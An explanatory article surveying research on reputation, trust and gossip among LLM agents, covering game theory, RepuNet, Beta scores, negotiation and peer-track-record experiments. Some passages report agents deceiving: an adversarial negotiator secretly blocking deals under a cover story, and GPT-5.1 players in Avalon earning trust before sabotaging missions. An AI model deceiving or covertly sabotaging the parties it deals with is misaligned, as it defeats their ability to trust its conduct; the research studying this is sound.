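# Reputation among LLM agents: shared scores, private trust, gossip and claims linked to evidence

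## Trust, reputation and gossip among LLM agents

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and writes messages, usually with a memory of past events. An agent asked to find a supplier for a machine part, for example, searches, runs software tools, writes to other parties and keeps notes on their answers. Increasingly, those other parties are also agents. The World Economic Forum article *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) reports that agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people, while nobody has a reliable way to confirm who or what they are dealing with. Its author, Andrew Shikiar, heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards, so he has a stake in the problem he describes.

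Trust is fairly simple to manage inside one company, because the same people build all the agents, can read their logs and can switch off a faulty one. Agents with different owners have no such common overseer. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, describes open networks in which different organisations create the agents, the agents find one another as they go, and no trust exists between them at the start. One agent's output can then become another's instruction, evidence or ground for payment, so an error or a lie can spread. An agent's own account of its abilities is also limited evidence. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) notes that agents may describe their functions in free text and may change what they can do over time.

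Technical standards for agents mostly address problems other than trust. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compares five of them. The Model Context Protocol covers what an agent can do with tools, and Agent2Agent covers which agent handles a task. Of the five, only ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers which agents to trust.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list four options for an agent with a task: do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, pass it to an outside agent it has come to trust, or try a newcomer. They note that the outside agent may be serving another user, with objectives the delegator does not know. Reputation is relevant to the last two options.

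### Trust and reputation

The same paper, from Google DeepMind, defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. It defines trust as a private threshold that the delegator (the agent handing over the task) sets for the case at hand.

An agent can have a high reputation and still miss the threshold for a high-stakes task. Suppose a translation agent has done 1,000 jobs and its clients accepted 980 of them. A delegator who needs a restaurant menu translated into French, and requires a 90% acceptance rate, would hire it. Another who needs a merger contract translated might require 99.9% and would reject the agent based on the same history.

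Tomašev and colleagues also define trust as a degree of belief that the other agent can carry out the task within its explicit constraints and implicit intent. The delegator estimates this from the agent's record and whatever else it knows, then compares the estimate with the threshold for the task. The comparison determines trust in the everyday sense, which is one agent's willingness to rely on another agent (or on a claim) in a given situation.

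How much a delegator needs to trust an agent depends on how much harm a failure would do, whether it could be reversed, and how easily the result can be checked. If a program can verify a mathematical proof, the delegator hardly needs to trust whoever wrote it, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or extensive supervision. Reputation is therefore most useful when results are hard to check. It can determine the terms of a deal as well as whether one is made. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, low-trust agents work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a good record work with little intervention.

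Some evidence suggests that AI agents respond to a visible record in roughly this way. Infobae's *¿Qué pasa cuando la IA empieza a hacer negocios con la IA?* (2026), the Spanish version of a Harvard Business Review article, describes a simulated market in which AI agents represented firms on both sides. When agents could see reputation signals, they were more willing to engage with a counterparty, propose a first meeting and classify the opportunity as viable. The signals helped mainly with attention and screening, so they got firms considered but not necessarily trusted. Giving agents wider decision rights had its largest effect later, in the move from evaluation to commitment.

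Other researchers use "reputation" more broadly than the DeepMind paper does. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025; "MASs" are multi-agent systems) defines it as a set of collective beliefs about individuals. Yet each agent in the paper's system, RepuNet, keeps its own assessment of the others. To cover both uses, a reputation can be defined as a record or assessment of an agent's past conduct that others use to predict what it will do. A global reputation is one record or score per agent that every agent can read. A private reputation is one observer's assessment, which may differ from other observers' assessments.

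### Why good behaviour needs support

Trust, reputation and gossip matter mainly because agents often do not gain by treating one another well. Suppose two agents, A and B, can each do the other a favour. Doing the favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, and both agents decide at the same time. An agent cooperates if it does the favour and defects if it does not.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
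|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (3 against 2) or defects (0 against −1), and the same is true for B. Two agents that each pursue their own payoff therefore both get 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest case of a social dilemma, in which individual interest conflicts with the welfare of the group. The argument holds whenever the benefit *b* is larger than the cost *c* and *c* is above zero. An agent that has promised to test a piece of code before handing it on, and could skip the tests unnoticed, is in much the same position.

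Cooperation can be the better choice when the same two agents meet repeatedly. Under direct reciprocity (I help you because you helped me), an agent needs only its own memory of a partner, and it can answer a defection by refusing that partner all further favours. Let *w* be the probability that the two agents meet again after each encounter. Always cooperating yields *b − c* each time, for an expected total of (*b − c*)/(1 − *w*). Defecting yields *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore yields at least as much when *w* ≥ *c/b*, which is one in three with the numbers in the table.

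### Help between strangers

In a large open network, two agents may never meet again, so the victim of a defection may have no chance to retaliate directly. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) consider two other responses in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*. The victim could refuse to help anyone from then on, but this punishes innocent agents and reaches the defector only after many rounds, if at all. Or the whole population could stop cooperating after the first defection, but then a single mistake ends cooperation for everyone. Useful retaliation has to target the defector, so the strangers the defector meets next must know what it did.

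In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps others is helped in return by a third party who has learnt of it. Unlike direct reciprocity, which relies on an agent's own experience, it also draws on the experience of others.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a donation game to work out exactly how cooperation depends on information. In each round, agents are paired at random as donor and recipient, and the donor can pay *c* to give the recipient *b*. Agents switch roles every round, and no pair meets twice. The researchers assume that players care only about their own total payoff, and look for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player could gain by changing strategy alone at any point in the game.

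If the number of rounds is finite and known, everybody defects, however much they can see. A donor in the last round has nothing to gain by giving, so the round before it loses its point too, and the reasoning runs back to the start. If the game has no end, the result turns on who observes what:

- When only the donor and the recipient see the donor's choice, universal defection is the only equilibrium.
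- When everybody sees every choice, cooperation can hold if γ ≥ *c/b*, where γ is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's.
- When only the two participants see the choice but the recipient broadcasts a message about it, cooperation can hold under the same condition.

A donor who gives loses *c* now and, as a recipient in good standing, receives *b* in the next round, which is worth γ*b* today. Giving is worthwhile if γ*b* is at least *c*. But the donor gains that good standing only if the next donor, a stranger, can find out about the gift.

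Information is necessary here but not sufficient. Even with broadcast messages, universal defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to give if donors ignore the messages or recipients send false ones. These theorems also assume ideal players. When Zhu and colleagues ran the endless game with LLM agents and no gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never donated, consistent with the theory, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36%. Zhu and colleagues see a tendency in chat models to over-cooperate where it does not serve their interest, and GPT-4o Mini's figure looks like an example. Because a language model can be generous without any reputation at stake, a careful experiment has to separate this generosity from reciprocity.

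Cooperation does not require perfect information about reputations. In the simplest evolutionary model, successful strategies spread without anyone reasoning about them, and cooperators help everyone except known defectors. If an agent knows a stranger's reputation with probability *q*, a lone defector among cooperators earns *b*(1 − *q*) on average, from those who have not heard about it, while a cooperator earns *b − c*. The defector therefore earns less than a cooperator once *q* exceeds *c/b*, which is again one in three with the numbers above. Human subjects in laboratory games of this kind show some of the expected pattern. Nowak and Sigmund report that people are much more likely to donate when they know that their own score will reach others.

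The amount of information agents need can grow quickly. Under the simplest scoring rule, an agent's score falls whenever it refuses help, so refusing to help a known cheat lowers its score as much as cheating does. A fairer rule excuses an agent for refusing to help recipients with bad reputations. To apply it, an observer must also know the recipient's reputation, which depends on that agent's dealings with others, whose reputations matter in turn. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* splits a social norm into an assessment rule, which determines how actions change reputations, and an action rule, which prescribes how to treat an agent with a given reputation. This split is similar to the one between reputation and trust, where two agents may agree on what a third has done but disagree on what it deserves.

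### Three questions about any reputation

Writers on the subject often conflate who holds a reputation record, what it is about, and where it came from. Everyone may hold the record, or only a single observer. It may be about an agent as a whole, one of its skills, or a single claim such as "agent B altered the file". It may come from an encounter (an interaction in which the holder saw the behaviour at first hand) or from somebody else's report.

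Three familiar cases come out differently.

| | Who holds it | What it is about | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online seller's rating | Everyone who visits the site | The seller as a whole | Reports by past buyers |
| A colleague's private opinion that you are good at statistics | That colleague | One skill | Encounters, for the most part |
| An accusation posted to a shared channel with the log entry attached | Everyone in the channel | One claim | A report that points back to a record |

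The answers vary independently. If the accuser sends the same message to one agent alone, only the first answer changes. A private opinion need not be first-hand: a colleague may think badly of somebody because of hearsay alone, and agents in RepuNet form assessments of agents they have never met. Each buyer who rated the seller had dealt with them, but a reader who relies on the average rating has not.

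Existing designs for agents fall in different parts of the same grid. ERC-8004 has a public registry where clients post tagged numerical feedback about an agent and can later revoke it, which makes it a global record built from reports. A separate registry holds attestations from independent validators, who may have re-run the agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues describe two kinds of record that are open to inspection. One is a ledger of completed tasks, which would give each agent a single history. The other is a "web of trust" in which other agents issue signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents.

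An accusation with a log entry attached is an evidence-linked claim, meaning it is stored with a pointer to the observation or record that supports it. A reader can judge the claim separately from their opinion of the accuser.

### Gossip, and the protocols of the same name

Gossip is a report about an absent third party, passed from one agent to others. The witness is the agent that reports behaviour it observed itself. In the donation game of Zhu and colleagues, the recipient witnesses the donor's choice and the rest of the community is the audience. Gossip can inform strangers without a central record-keeper, which makes it attractive for agents with different owners. Nowak and Sigmund noted that gossip may bring a group to a common view of somebody, but may also be used to spread false rumours and manipulate listeners.

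Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also used "gossip" to mean a way of spreading data through a network. In a gossip protocol, each machine regularly picks another, often at random, and the two exchange data. The number of machines that hold a new item roughly doubles each round, so about 15 rounds are enough to reach 25,000 machines. The item could be a software setting or a search request, and need not concern anybody's conduct. The goal is for all the machines to hold the same copy.

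In reputational gossip, the witness decides whether to speak and how harshly, and the listener decides how much to believe. A system can combine this with a gossip protocol, which engineers may well use to distribute reputation scores or accusations. The protocol determines how fast a message spreads but doesn't check whether it is true, so a false accusation reaches the 25,000 machines in the same 15 rounds as a true one.

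## How agents judge themselves and each other from direct encounters

After an encounter, an agent has to turn what it saw into something it can use next time, either by writing down an opinion or by counting good and bad events. Agents in RepuNet write opinions. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested RepuNet in two scenarios in *A Reputation System for Large Language Model-based Multi-agent Systems*, and the version that Ren and colleagues presented in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, adds a third. In both versions, the language model behind each agent writes every assessment in response to a prompt, with no formula for updating reputations.

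### RepuNet's record and links

A reputation in RepuNet has five parts. Suppose agent A invested money with agent B, who promised to share the profit and kept all of it. A's record of B might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Agent B |
| Scenario | Investment |
| Role | Trustee (the party that manages the money) |
| Verbal judgement | Promised to share the profit, then kept it |
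| Score, from −1 to 1 | −0.7 |

The scenario and role matter because the same agent may be a fair investor and a dishonest trustee.

A peer-reputation is one agent's recorded assessment of another. After agent A first meets agent B, A's model receives a memory of the encounter and instructions to judge B on traits such as trustworthiness, competence and pro-sociality (the inclination to help and cooperate). The model writes a verbal judgement and divides a total of 1 among five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". If the levels count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, a division of 0.2 neutral, 0.6 good and 0.2 very good gives a score of 0.5.

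After a later encounter, the model also receives A's previous record of B, which the new record then replaces. A's opinion after fifty encounters therefore rests mostly on the fiftieth and on a short summary of the first forty-nine. Ren and colleagues expect that agents running on different models might form different reputations from the same behaviour, but they did not test mixed groups.

A then decides whether to deal with B again. The model receives A's character description, the memory of the encounter and the new record, and outputs yes or no with a reason. A "yes" creates or keeps a link from A to B, and a "no" removes it. Links run one way, so B may keep its link to A even after A has cut its link to B. Gossip can also lead an agent to cut a link, but not to form one with an agent it has never met.

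### Cooperation with and without RepuNet

Ren and colleagues put 20 LLM agents in each scenario:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Agents play many rounds, and their partners may change from round to round.
- **Energy saving.** Agents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that reduces electricity use. Joining is inconvenient but benefits everyone. Agents talk to one another for 200 rounds and can change their decision every five.
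- **Investment.** A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, and an investor decides whether to accept and how much to put in. The money doubles, and the trustee either pays out as agreed or does not. This lasts 100 rounds. Each pairing has an even chance of being random or following reputation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents running on GPT-4o mini had a cooperation rate of 93% with RepuNet and 9% without it. The rates were 95% and 10% for Qwen3 Plus, and 95% and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

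Ren and colleagues also report an ablation for the other two scenarios, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The figures are averages for GPT-4o mini over the last five rounds of five runs.

| | Joined the energy programme | Successful investments |
|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 29% | 26% |
| Without RepuNet | 19% | 17% |

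Removing gossip lowered the results by only a few points, so most of the benefit evidently came from direct encounters. With RepuNet, cooperative agents also formed clusters and cut off the defectors. Without it, the investment network formed loose groups and then broke up.

It is less clear how RepuNet produced this cooperation. Cooperative agents may have found each other, or selfish agents may have behaved better to stay in favour. Ren and colleagues argue that agents act well to protect their reputations, and cite a strong correlation between an agent's cooperation and its average reputation. But the agents score one another partly on cooperation, so the correlation would appear even if no agent cared about its score. In the energy scenario, an agent with a bad reputation loses some conversation partners but no electricity, so protecting its reputation seems a weak reason to join.

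The prompts could explain some of the cooperation among RepuNet agents. These agents repeatedly rate themselves and others for trustworthiness and pro-sociality, while agents in the control runs do not. Frequent reminders that cooperation is a virtue might make agents cooperate more even if none of them kept a record. A control group with the same reminders but no stored reputations would separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of the reputations.

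Zhu and colleagues also object that RepuNet seeds its population with altruistic agents. According to the agent descriptions, ten of the twenty agents in every scenario are altruistic or community-minded, and the other ten are self-interested.

The difference between runs with and without RepuNet cannot be due to these altruists, because both kinds of run included them. Without RepuNet, about 4 in 20 agents (19%) joined the energy programme, so most of the altruists stayed out. With RepuNet, 17 in 20 (85%) joined, and at least 7 of those must have been self-interested.

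Still, RepuNet may need the altruists to get cooperation started. If reputation works by helping cooperators find one another, it can do little in a population that has none. The experiments support the claim that RepuNet can spread cooperation through a group that is already half altruistic. A run with twenty self-interested agents would test whether it can also produce cooperation without altruists.

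### What self-reputation adds

Each RepuNet agent also keeps a self-reputation, which Ren and colleagues define as its perception of how others evaluate it. They intended this to help agents keep behaving well. The ablation cannot show whether it does, because no run removes self-reputation alone. The runs "without reputations" remove both self-reputation and peer-reputation. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% in those runs, but their own figures are 29% and 26%, and the second has an error margin of 34 percentage points.

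Each agent has a written description of its character, which stays fixed, and a self-reputation, which changes with its conduct. After each encounter, the model rewrites the self-reputation using the character description, the memory of the encounter and the previous self-reputation. If an agent described as "dependable" breaks three promises in a row, its self-reputation can fall even though its description remains the same.

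However, none of the three inputs includes the other agents' assessments. For example, agent D might be described as a shrewd and reliable investor but, as a trustee, keep the profit every time, and the other 19 agents might each privately score it −0.8. After its latest deal, D's model would receive the flattering description, a memory of a deal in which D made money, and D's previous self-score of 0.8. Because competence is one of the traits to be rated and D has been competent, the model could easily give D 0.8 again.

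D might notice the distrust indirectly, for example if partners complain or turn down its proposals. But it updates its self-reputation only after an encounter, and it has fewer encounters as other agents cut their links to it. Its self-reputation therefore changes most slowly when most agents distrust it.

For an agent like D, self-reputation is a running self-assessment, which is useful but doesn't match the definition. To reflect how others see D, it would need input from them, such as a list of refusals or an average of their scores. RepuNet's databases already contain both kinds of score, so researchers could measure the gap between them, which for D is 1.6 on a scale 2 points wide.

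### Counting good and bad encounters

Older reputation systems often count events and apply a formula. A well-known example is the Beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002:

score = (1 + good) / (2 + good + bad)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad encounters with an agent.

| Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
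| 80 | 20 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

With no evidence, the score is 1/2. After eight good encounters and two bad ones, it is 9/12, or 0.75. This is lower than the raw share of good encounters, 0.8, because the formula keeps the score closer to 1/2 when there is little evidence. After a hundred encounters in the same proportion, the score is almost 0.8.

The formula comes from a simple model in which the other agent behaves well with some unknown probability *p*. Before any encounters, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *g* good and *b* bad encounters, the likelihood of each value is proportional to *p*^*g* (1 − *p*)^*b*. This is a Beta distribution with mean (1 + *g*)/(2 + *g* + *b*).

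The mean doesn't show how much evidence there is. A stranger and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad encounters both score 0.5, although the second is known to be unreliable. The spread of the distribution distinguishes them, since the standard deviation is about 0.29 for the stranger and 0.05 for the other agent.

Unlike a RepuNet record, a Beta score does not depend on the order of events, and anyone with the counts can recompute it. But somebody has to decide which actions are good or bad, and this often depends on context, as when an agent refuses to help a known cheat. The basic formula also weighs small and large favours equally, and hostile raters can submit false counts.

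*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for agents that negotiate. The LLM reads the transcript and counts good and bad events, and ordinary code computes the score. An event is good if, for example, a party accepts an offer that meets its own stated conditions. It is bad if a party demands one option, rejects it when offered, and demands another without explanation, but not if the party is merely firm.

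Each negotiation adds at most one unit of evidence, however many events the agent counts. Three good events and one bad one add 0.75 to the good evidence and 0.25 to the bad, which gives a new partner a score of 1.75/3, or 0.58. The code multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9 after each negotiation, so old conduct gradually matters less.

### Trust in repeated negotiations

Sarker and colleagues test whether such scores help LLM agents reach agreements. The same five parties negotiate 20 different projects in a row. Each project has five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Every party has private scores for the options and a threshold, the value it gets if there is no deal. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's, and the parties have up to 15 rounds to find one.

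One of the five is an adversary that secretly wants no agreement and must keep its public explanations consistent with its cover. The four honest parties do not need its vote, and every project has at least seven deals that meet all of their thresholds.

The agents do not carry transcripts from one negotiation to the next, only a trust score for each counterpart. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways to produce these scores:

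- **Beta.** The agent counts events and the code does the rest.
- **Rubric.** The agent rates each party on five measures, such as how often it cast a decisive rejection, how much support its proposals received and whether its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
- **Free-form.** The agent chooses its own criteria.

In the rubric and free-form methods, the new score is 70% the old score and 30% the agent's judgement of the latest negotiation.

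The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning switched on. Sarker and colleagues excluded four other model configurations from this analysis because those agents either often accepted deals below their own thresholds or reached agreement over 94% of the time without trust scores.

An honest agent "detects" the adversary if it trusts the adversary less than it trusts any other party. The detection rates below are from the main set of projects, where two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers that held out for more than their threshold. Each range covers agents with and without advice on how to use the scores.

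| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Beta | Between 89.5% and 95.4% | Between 89.5% and 95.4% |

Counting came second for both models, but it was the only method that worked well for both, so it is the safest choice when it is unclear which method suits a model.

The adversary stood out mainly because the honest parties' Beta scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. Its own score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 a newcomer starts with, because the agents found little to count against it. This gap is enough to identify the adversary among long-standing partners, but in a group with changing membership the score could not distinguish a careful saboteur from a newcomer.

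The rubric had a different weakness, which was that it could give honest hard bargainers low trust scores. Gemini agents using it ranked an honest party below the adversary in about 10% of comparisons, and most of their votes on proposals from low-trust parties were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. Several of the rubric's measures count rejections or failed proposals, and a stubborn honest party can produce many of both.

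#### Why detection did not lead to agreement

Without trust scores, Gemini agents reached a deal in 47% of the main negotiations and Grok agents in 41.5%. Adding the scores, with only a general definition of trust, did not significantly raise either rate.

Agreement rose, mostly for Grok, when Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the scores in proposals and votes. The largest gains came in a second set of projects with only one hard bargainer, where Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5% without trust to 68.5% with Beta scores and instructions. Gemini had the highest detection rate in the main set but no significant gain in agreement there. Its best result in the second set was an increase from 36.5% to 52.5%, with free-form scores.

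The instructions had little effect without informative scores. In the second set, Grok agents that received the same instructions reached agreement 49% of the time when everyone had a score of 0.5, and 55.5% of the time when scores were random. Neither result was significantly better than having no trust scores.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of these scores the trust-agreement gap, which is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instructions, and the rate it actually reaches. They couldn't test every possible instruction, so they estimated a minimum for the gap by giving scores formed by agents without instructions to agents with instructions. For Grok with Beta scores in the second set, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66%, so the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points. In the main set, Grok's gains were only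 3.5 to 8 points across the three methods and could be due to chance.

The voting rule helps to explain what went wrong. Suppose a deal is worth 77 points to a hard bargainer whose threshold is 67. The proposer and two other honest parties vote for it, and the adversary votes against it. The deal needs one more vote to pass, so the hard bargainer decides the outcome. It votes no to hold out for a better offer, and the deal fails.

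In the main set, this kind of near miss occurred in around 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the adversary, but only 0.8% of cases included reasoning that the adversary's rejection made the bargainer's vote decisive.

Trust did affect other decisions. Agents accepted 15 to 28% of the adversary's proposals, compared with 48 to 60% of honest ones. With instructions, 41 to 52% of the proposals examined were designed to pass without the adversary's vote, compared with at most 13% when agents had no trust scores. Instructions also made Grok's hard bargainers more willing to settle, often on the grounds that the adversary would keep blocking. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74 to 94% of their deciding rejections, which may be why instructions helped them so little.

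### Using a peer's track record

The negotiators received a numerical summary of the past. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether LLMs can draw their own conclusions from a peer's past answers. A model has to answer a question after seeing its peers' answers to that question and to earlier ones (usually five).

Zhou and colleagues trained small LLMs by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct final answers. The first experiments had two peers, one always right and one always wrong. One model, Qwen 2.5-3B, answered 86.5% of a set of maths problems correctly when it could see the peers' reasoning.

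To test whether Qwen was using the peers' track records, their behaviour was swapped at test time, so that the previously reliable peer was now wrong and the unreliable one right. A model that relied on the records would have followed the wrong peer, but Qwen's accuracy fell only to 81.1%, so it was mostly judging the current answers.

The model also copied its peers too readily. When both peers gave wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 48.7%. When they gave wrong answers without any reasoning, its accuracy was 5.4%, compared with 73% in the normal version of that test. The model had not learnt to check the records or to rely on its own work.

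In Zhou and colleagues' solution, Epistemic Context Learning, the model first writes a profile of how reliable each peer is. It sees only the history at this stage, so it has to base the profile on past conduct. It then receives the profile, the new question and the current answers. Without any training, this method raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on coding problems from 50% to 75.7% in the version where peers gave only answers.

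Training helped further when the researchers also rewarded the model for naming the reliable peer. But when the model saw everything at once, the same reward lowered accuracy on the maths problems, again with answers only, from 73% to 62.2%, because the model learnt to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

A harder test had four peers, three of which added small errors to plausible reasoning. On GPQA, a set of science questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% when it saw only the peers' current answers and 100% with the two-step method. GPT-5.2 rose from 92.5% to 97.5%, while GPT-5-mini fell from 87.5% to 85%. The test had only 40 questions, each worth 2.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little. One peer was always right, which makes a track record more informative than it would usually be.

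When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with models using the two-step method, accuracy fell sharply, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. This is good evidence that the models now relied on the records. Relying on records also means that a peer with a good history can mislead them, and Zhou and colleagues warn of reliable peers that later fail or become compromised.

### Earning trust before a betrayal

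An adversary can deliberately build a good history. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied LLM agents in Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and the evil players know each other. A leader proposes a team for each mission and everyone votes on it. Each team member then secretly chooses whether the mission should succeed, and it fails if anyone chooses "fail". The good side needs three successful missions out of five. Even then, the evil side wins if it identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

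The April 2026 study covers 188 games between agents running on GPT-5.1. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games, with new random roles each time. After each game, they learnt everyone's role and kept notes about one another for later games.

The players' reputations depended on their roles. Players described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good, and never after games in which he was evil. For Alice, the figures were 28 and 1. Some of this may be hindsight, since the agents knew the roles when they wrote the notes and might have seen the same quiet play as honest in a good player but cunning in an evil one.

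These reputations seem to have influenced who got onto teams. Ellawela counted positive words about each player up to game 20. In the remaining games, the two players with the most praise joined approved teams 46% more often than the two with the least. The difference was 38% after excluding cases where players chose themselves.

It is doubtful that this was sensible, because roles were random. Alice's record of being good in past games was no evidence that she would be good in the next one. At best, other players could learn how she tended to behave in each role. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role.

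Evil players also gained trust within a single game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging later ones. They did this in nine of twelve games when Ellawela set the model's reasoning effort to medium or high, and in none of six games at low effort. In 76 other five-player games at low effort, they did it in 27 (36%). The samples are small, and the tactic was slightly more common at medium effort (five of six games) than at high effort (four of six). More reasoning may make this deception more likely, but the study cannot show by how much.

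A simple count of past conduct would not expose such a player in time. After two successful missions, the player's Beta score would be (1 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 0.75, the same as for an agent with eight good encounters and two bad ones.

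## How second-hand reports change a reputation

An agent that relies only on its own encounters learns that another agent is untrustworthy only after being betrayed. A warning from an earlier victim could reach it sooner, but the agent then has to decide how much a second-hand report should change an opinion formed from its own experience.

Suppose agent A has hired agent B five times to clean up data, and B did good work four times and bad work once. Agent C now tells A that B botched ten jobs.

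When C tells A about B, A has to judge how reliable C's report is. C may compete with B for work, may be repeating a rumour, or may be unable to tell good work from bad. C's record as a business partner is only a rough guide to its reliability as a source, since an agent can pay its bills on time and still slander its rivals.

A also has to judge the content of C's report. "Botched" could mean corrupted data or a delivery one hour late. Ten failures in ten jobs are much worse than ten in a thousand, and C chose which jobs to mention.

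The right response also depends on what A already knows. If A has had 500 good encounters with B, ten reported failures should barely matter, unless B has recently changed. If A has never met B, the report is its only evidence.

### RepuNet's gossip step

In RepuNet, the listener's language model makes these judgements. After each encounter, an agent uses its character description to assess how satisfied it is with the other agent's behaviour, then decides whether to gossip. Ren and colleagues based this on people's tendency to gossip when somebody has pleased or annoyed them.

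The listener's model receives the gossip and any previous record the listener has of the absent agent, then writes a new record. As defined, this step has no separate input for the listener's opinion of the gossiper, so whether the model gives less weight to an unreliable gossiper depends on how it interprets the message.

The listener can then keep or cut its link to the absent agent. It cannot link to a stranger based on gossip alone, because RepuNet agents create links only after a direct encounter.

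This means that positive gossip can at most preserve a link that negative gossip could end. Yet Ren and colleagues found that a sentiment classifier rated about 90% of the gossip from GPT-4o mini agents in the energy-saving scenario as positive. Agents that came up in gossip more often also tended to have higher reputations. Ren and colleagues conclude that LLM agents, unlike humans, prefer to share positive gossip.

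"Prefer" may be too strong, because most agents had joined the energy programme by the last rounds, so there was much more conduct to praise than to condemn. The classifier may also have missed polite criticism. A better test would compare how often agents gossip after encounters that pleased them and after those that did not.

The shortage of bad gossip may help explain why removing gossip lowered cooperation by only a few points, with overlapping error margins in all three scenarios.

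### Discounting testimony

A system that counts events can make the discount explicit. The listener multiplies the reported events by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, then adds them to its own counts in the Beta formula:

score = (1 + *g* + *wG*) / (2 + *g* + *b* + *w*(*G* + *B*))

*g* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad encounters the listener has had, and *G* and *B* are the numbers the witness reports. In the example, A has had 4 good encounters and 1 bad one, and C reports 0 good and 10 bad.

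| Weight of C's report | Bad encounters it adds | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.29 |

At full weight, what C says outweighs everything A has seen. At a weight of 0.2, B's score falls close to 0.5, the score of a stranger, so A might still hire B but would probably check the work.

A fixed weight limits the effect of each reported event, but not the total effect. If C claims 100 bad encounters instead of 10, B's score falls to 0.19 even at a weight of 0.2. Five witnesses who each report ten bad encounters at that weight lower B's score as much as one witness who reports ten and whom A trusts completely.

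A could guard against exaggeration with a cap, for example by never letting testimony count for more than A's own five encounters. B's score could then not fall below 0.42. But a cap would not stop A from counting the same ten jobs five times if all five witnesses heard the story from C. A could only discover this repetition from a record of where each report came from.

### A merging rule that tests the witness

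*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted testimony to teams of LLM agents that answer questions together. Its system, RAPS, borrows from ad-hoc networks, in which devices pass on one another's messages without a central operator and some devices may misbehave. When an agent publishes a message, a program called a broker sends it to agents with suitable roles, except any that the sender considers unreliable.

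Each agent keeps three Beta ratings of every peer it deals with:

- **First-hand rating:** the quality of the peer's work, as the agent has seen it.
- **Trust rating:** the peer's reliability as a witness.
- **Overall reputation:** the agent's own evidence combined with reports from others.

RAPS counts misbehaviour as 1 and good behaviour as 0, so a high score is bad. When a peer replies, an LLM auditor decides whether the reply is useful or has a fault such as a factual error. The agent multiplies its old counts by 0.9 and adds the new result. The broker avoids peers with an overall score of 0.7 or more. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68 after one bad reply and 0.77 after two, so without testimony from others, the auditor has to catch two bad replies before the broker avoids the newcomer.

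An agent can also ask witnesses for their first-hand ratings of a peer. It compares each rating with its own overall score for that peer, using a deviation test:

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂) ≥ *δ*

Here *m*₁ and *v*₁ are the mean and variance of the witness's rating, *m*₂ and *v*₂ are those of the listener's, and *δ* is a tolerance. If the result is at least *δ*, the report is incompatible with the listener's opinion and counts against the witness's trust rating. A smaller result counts in the witness's favour.

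The listener accepts a report if it passes the test or comes from a witness it already trusts. (As printed, the formula for trusted witnesses admits those with *high* trust scores. Since a high score means many incompatible reports, the inequality is presumably the wrong way round.) The listener then merges the report:

- bad count ← bad count + *ω* × the witness's bad count
- good count ← good count + *ω* × the witness's good count

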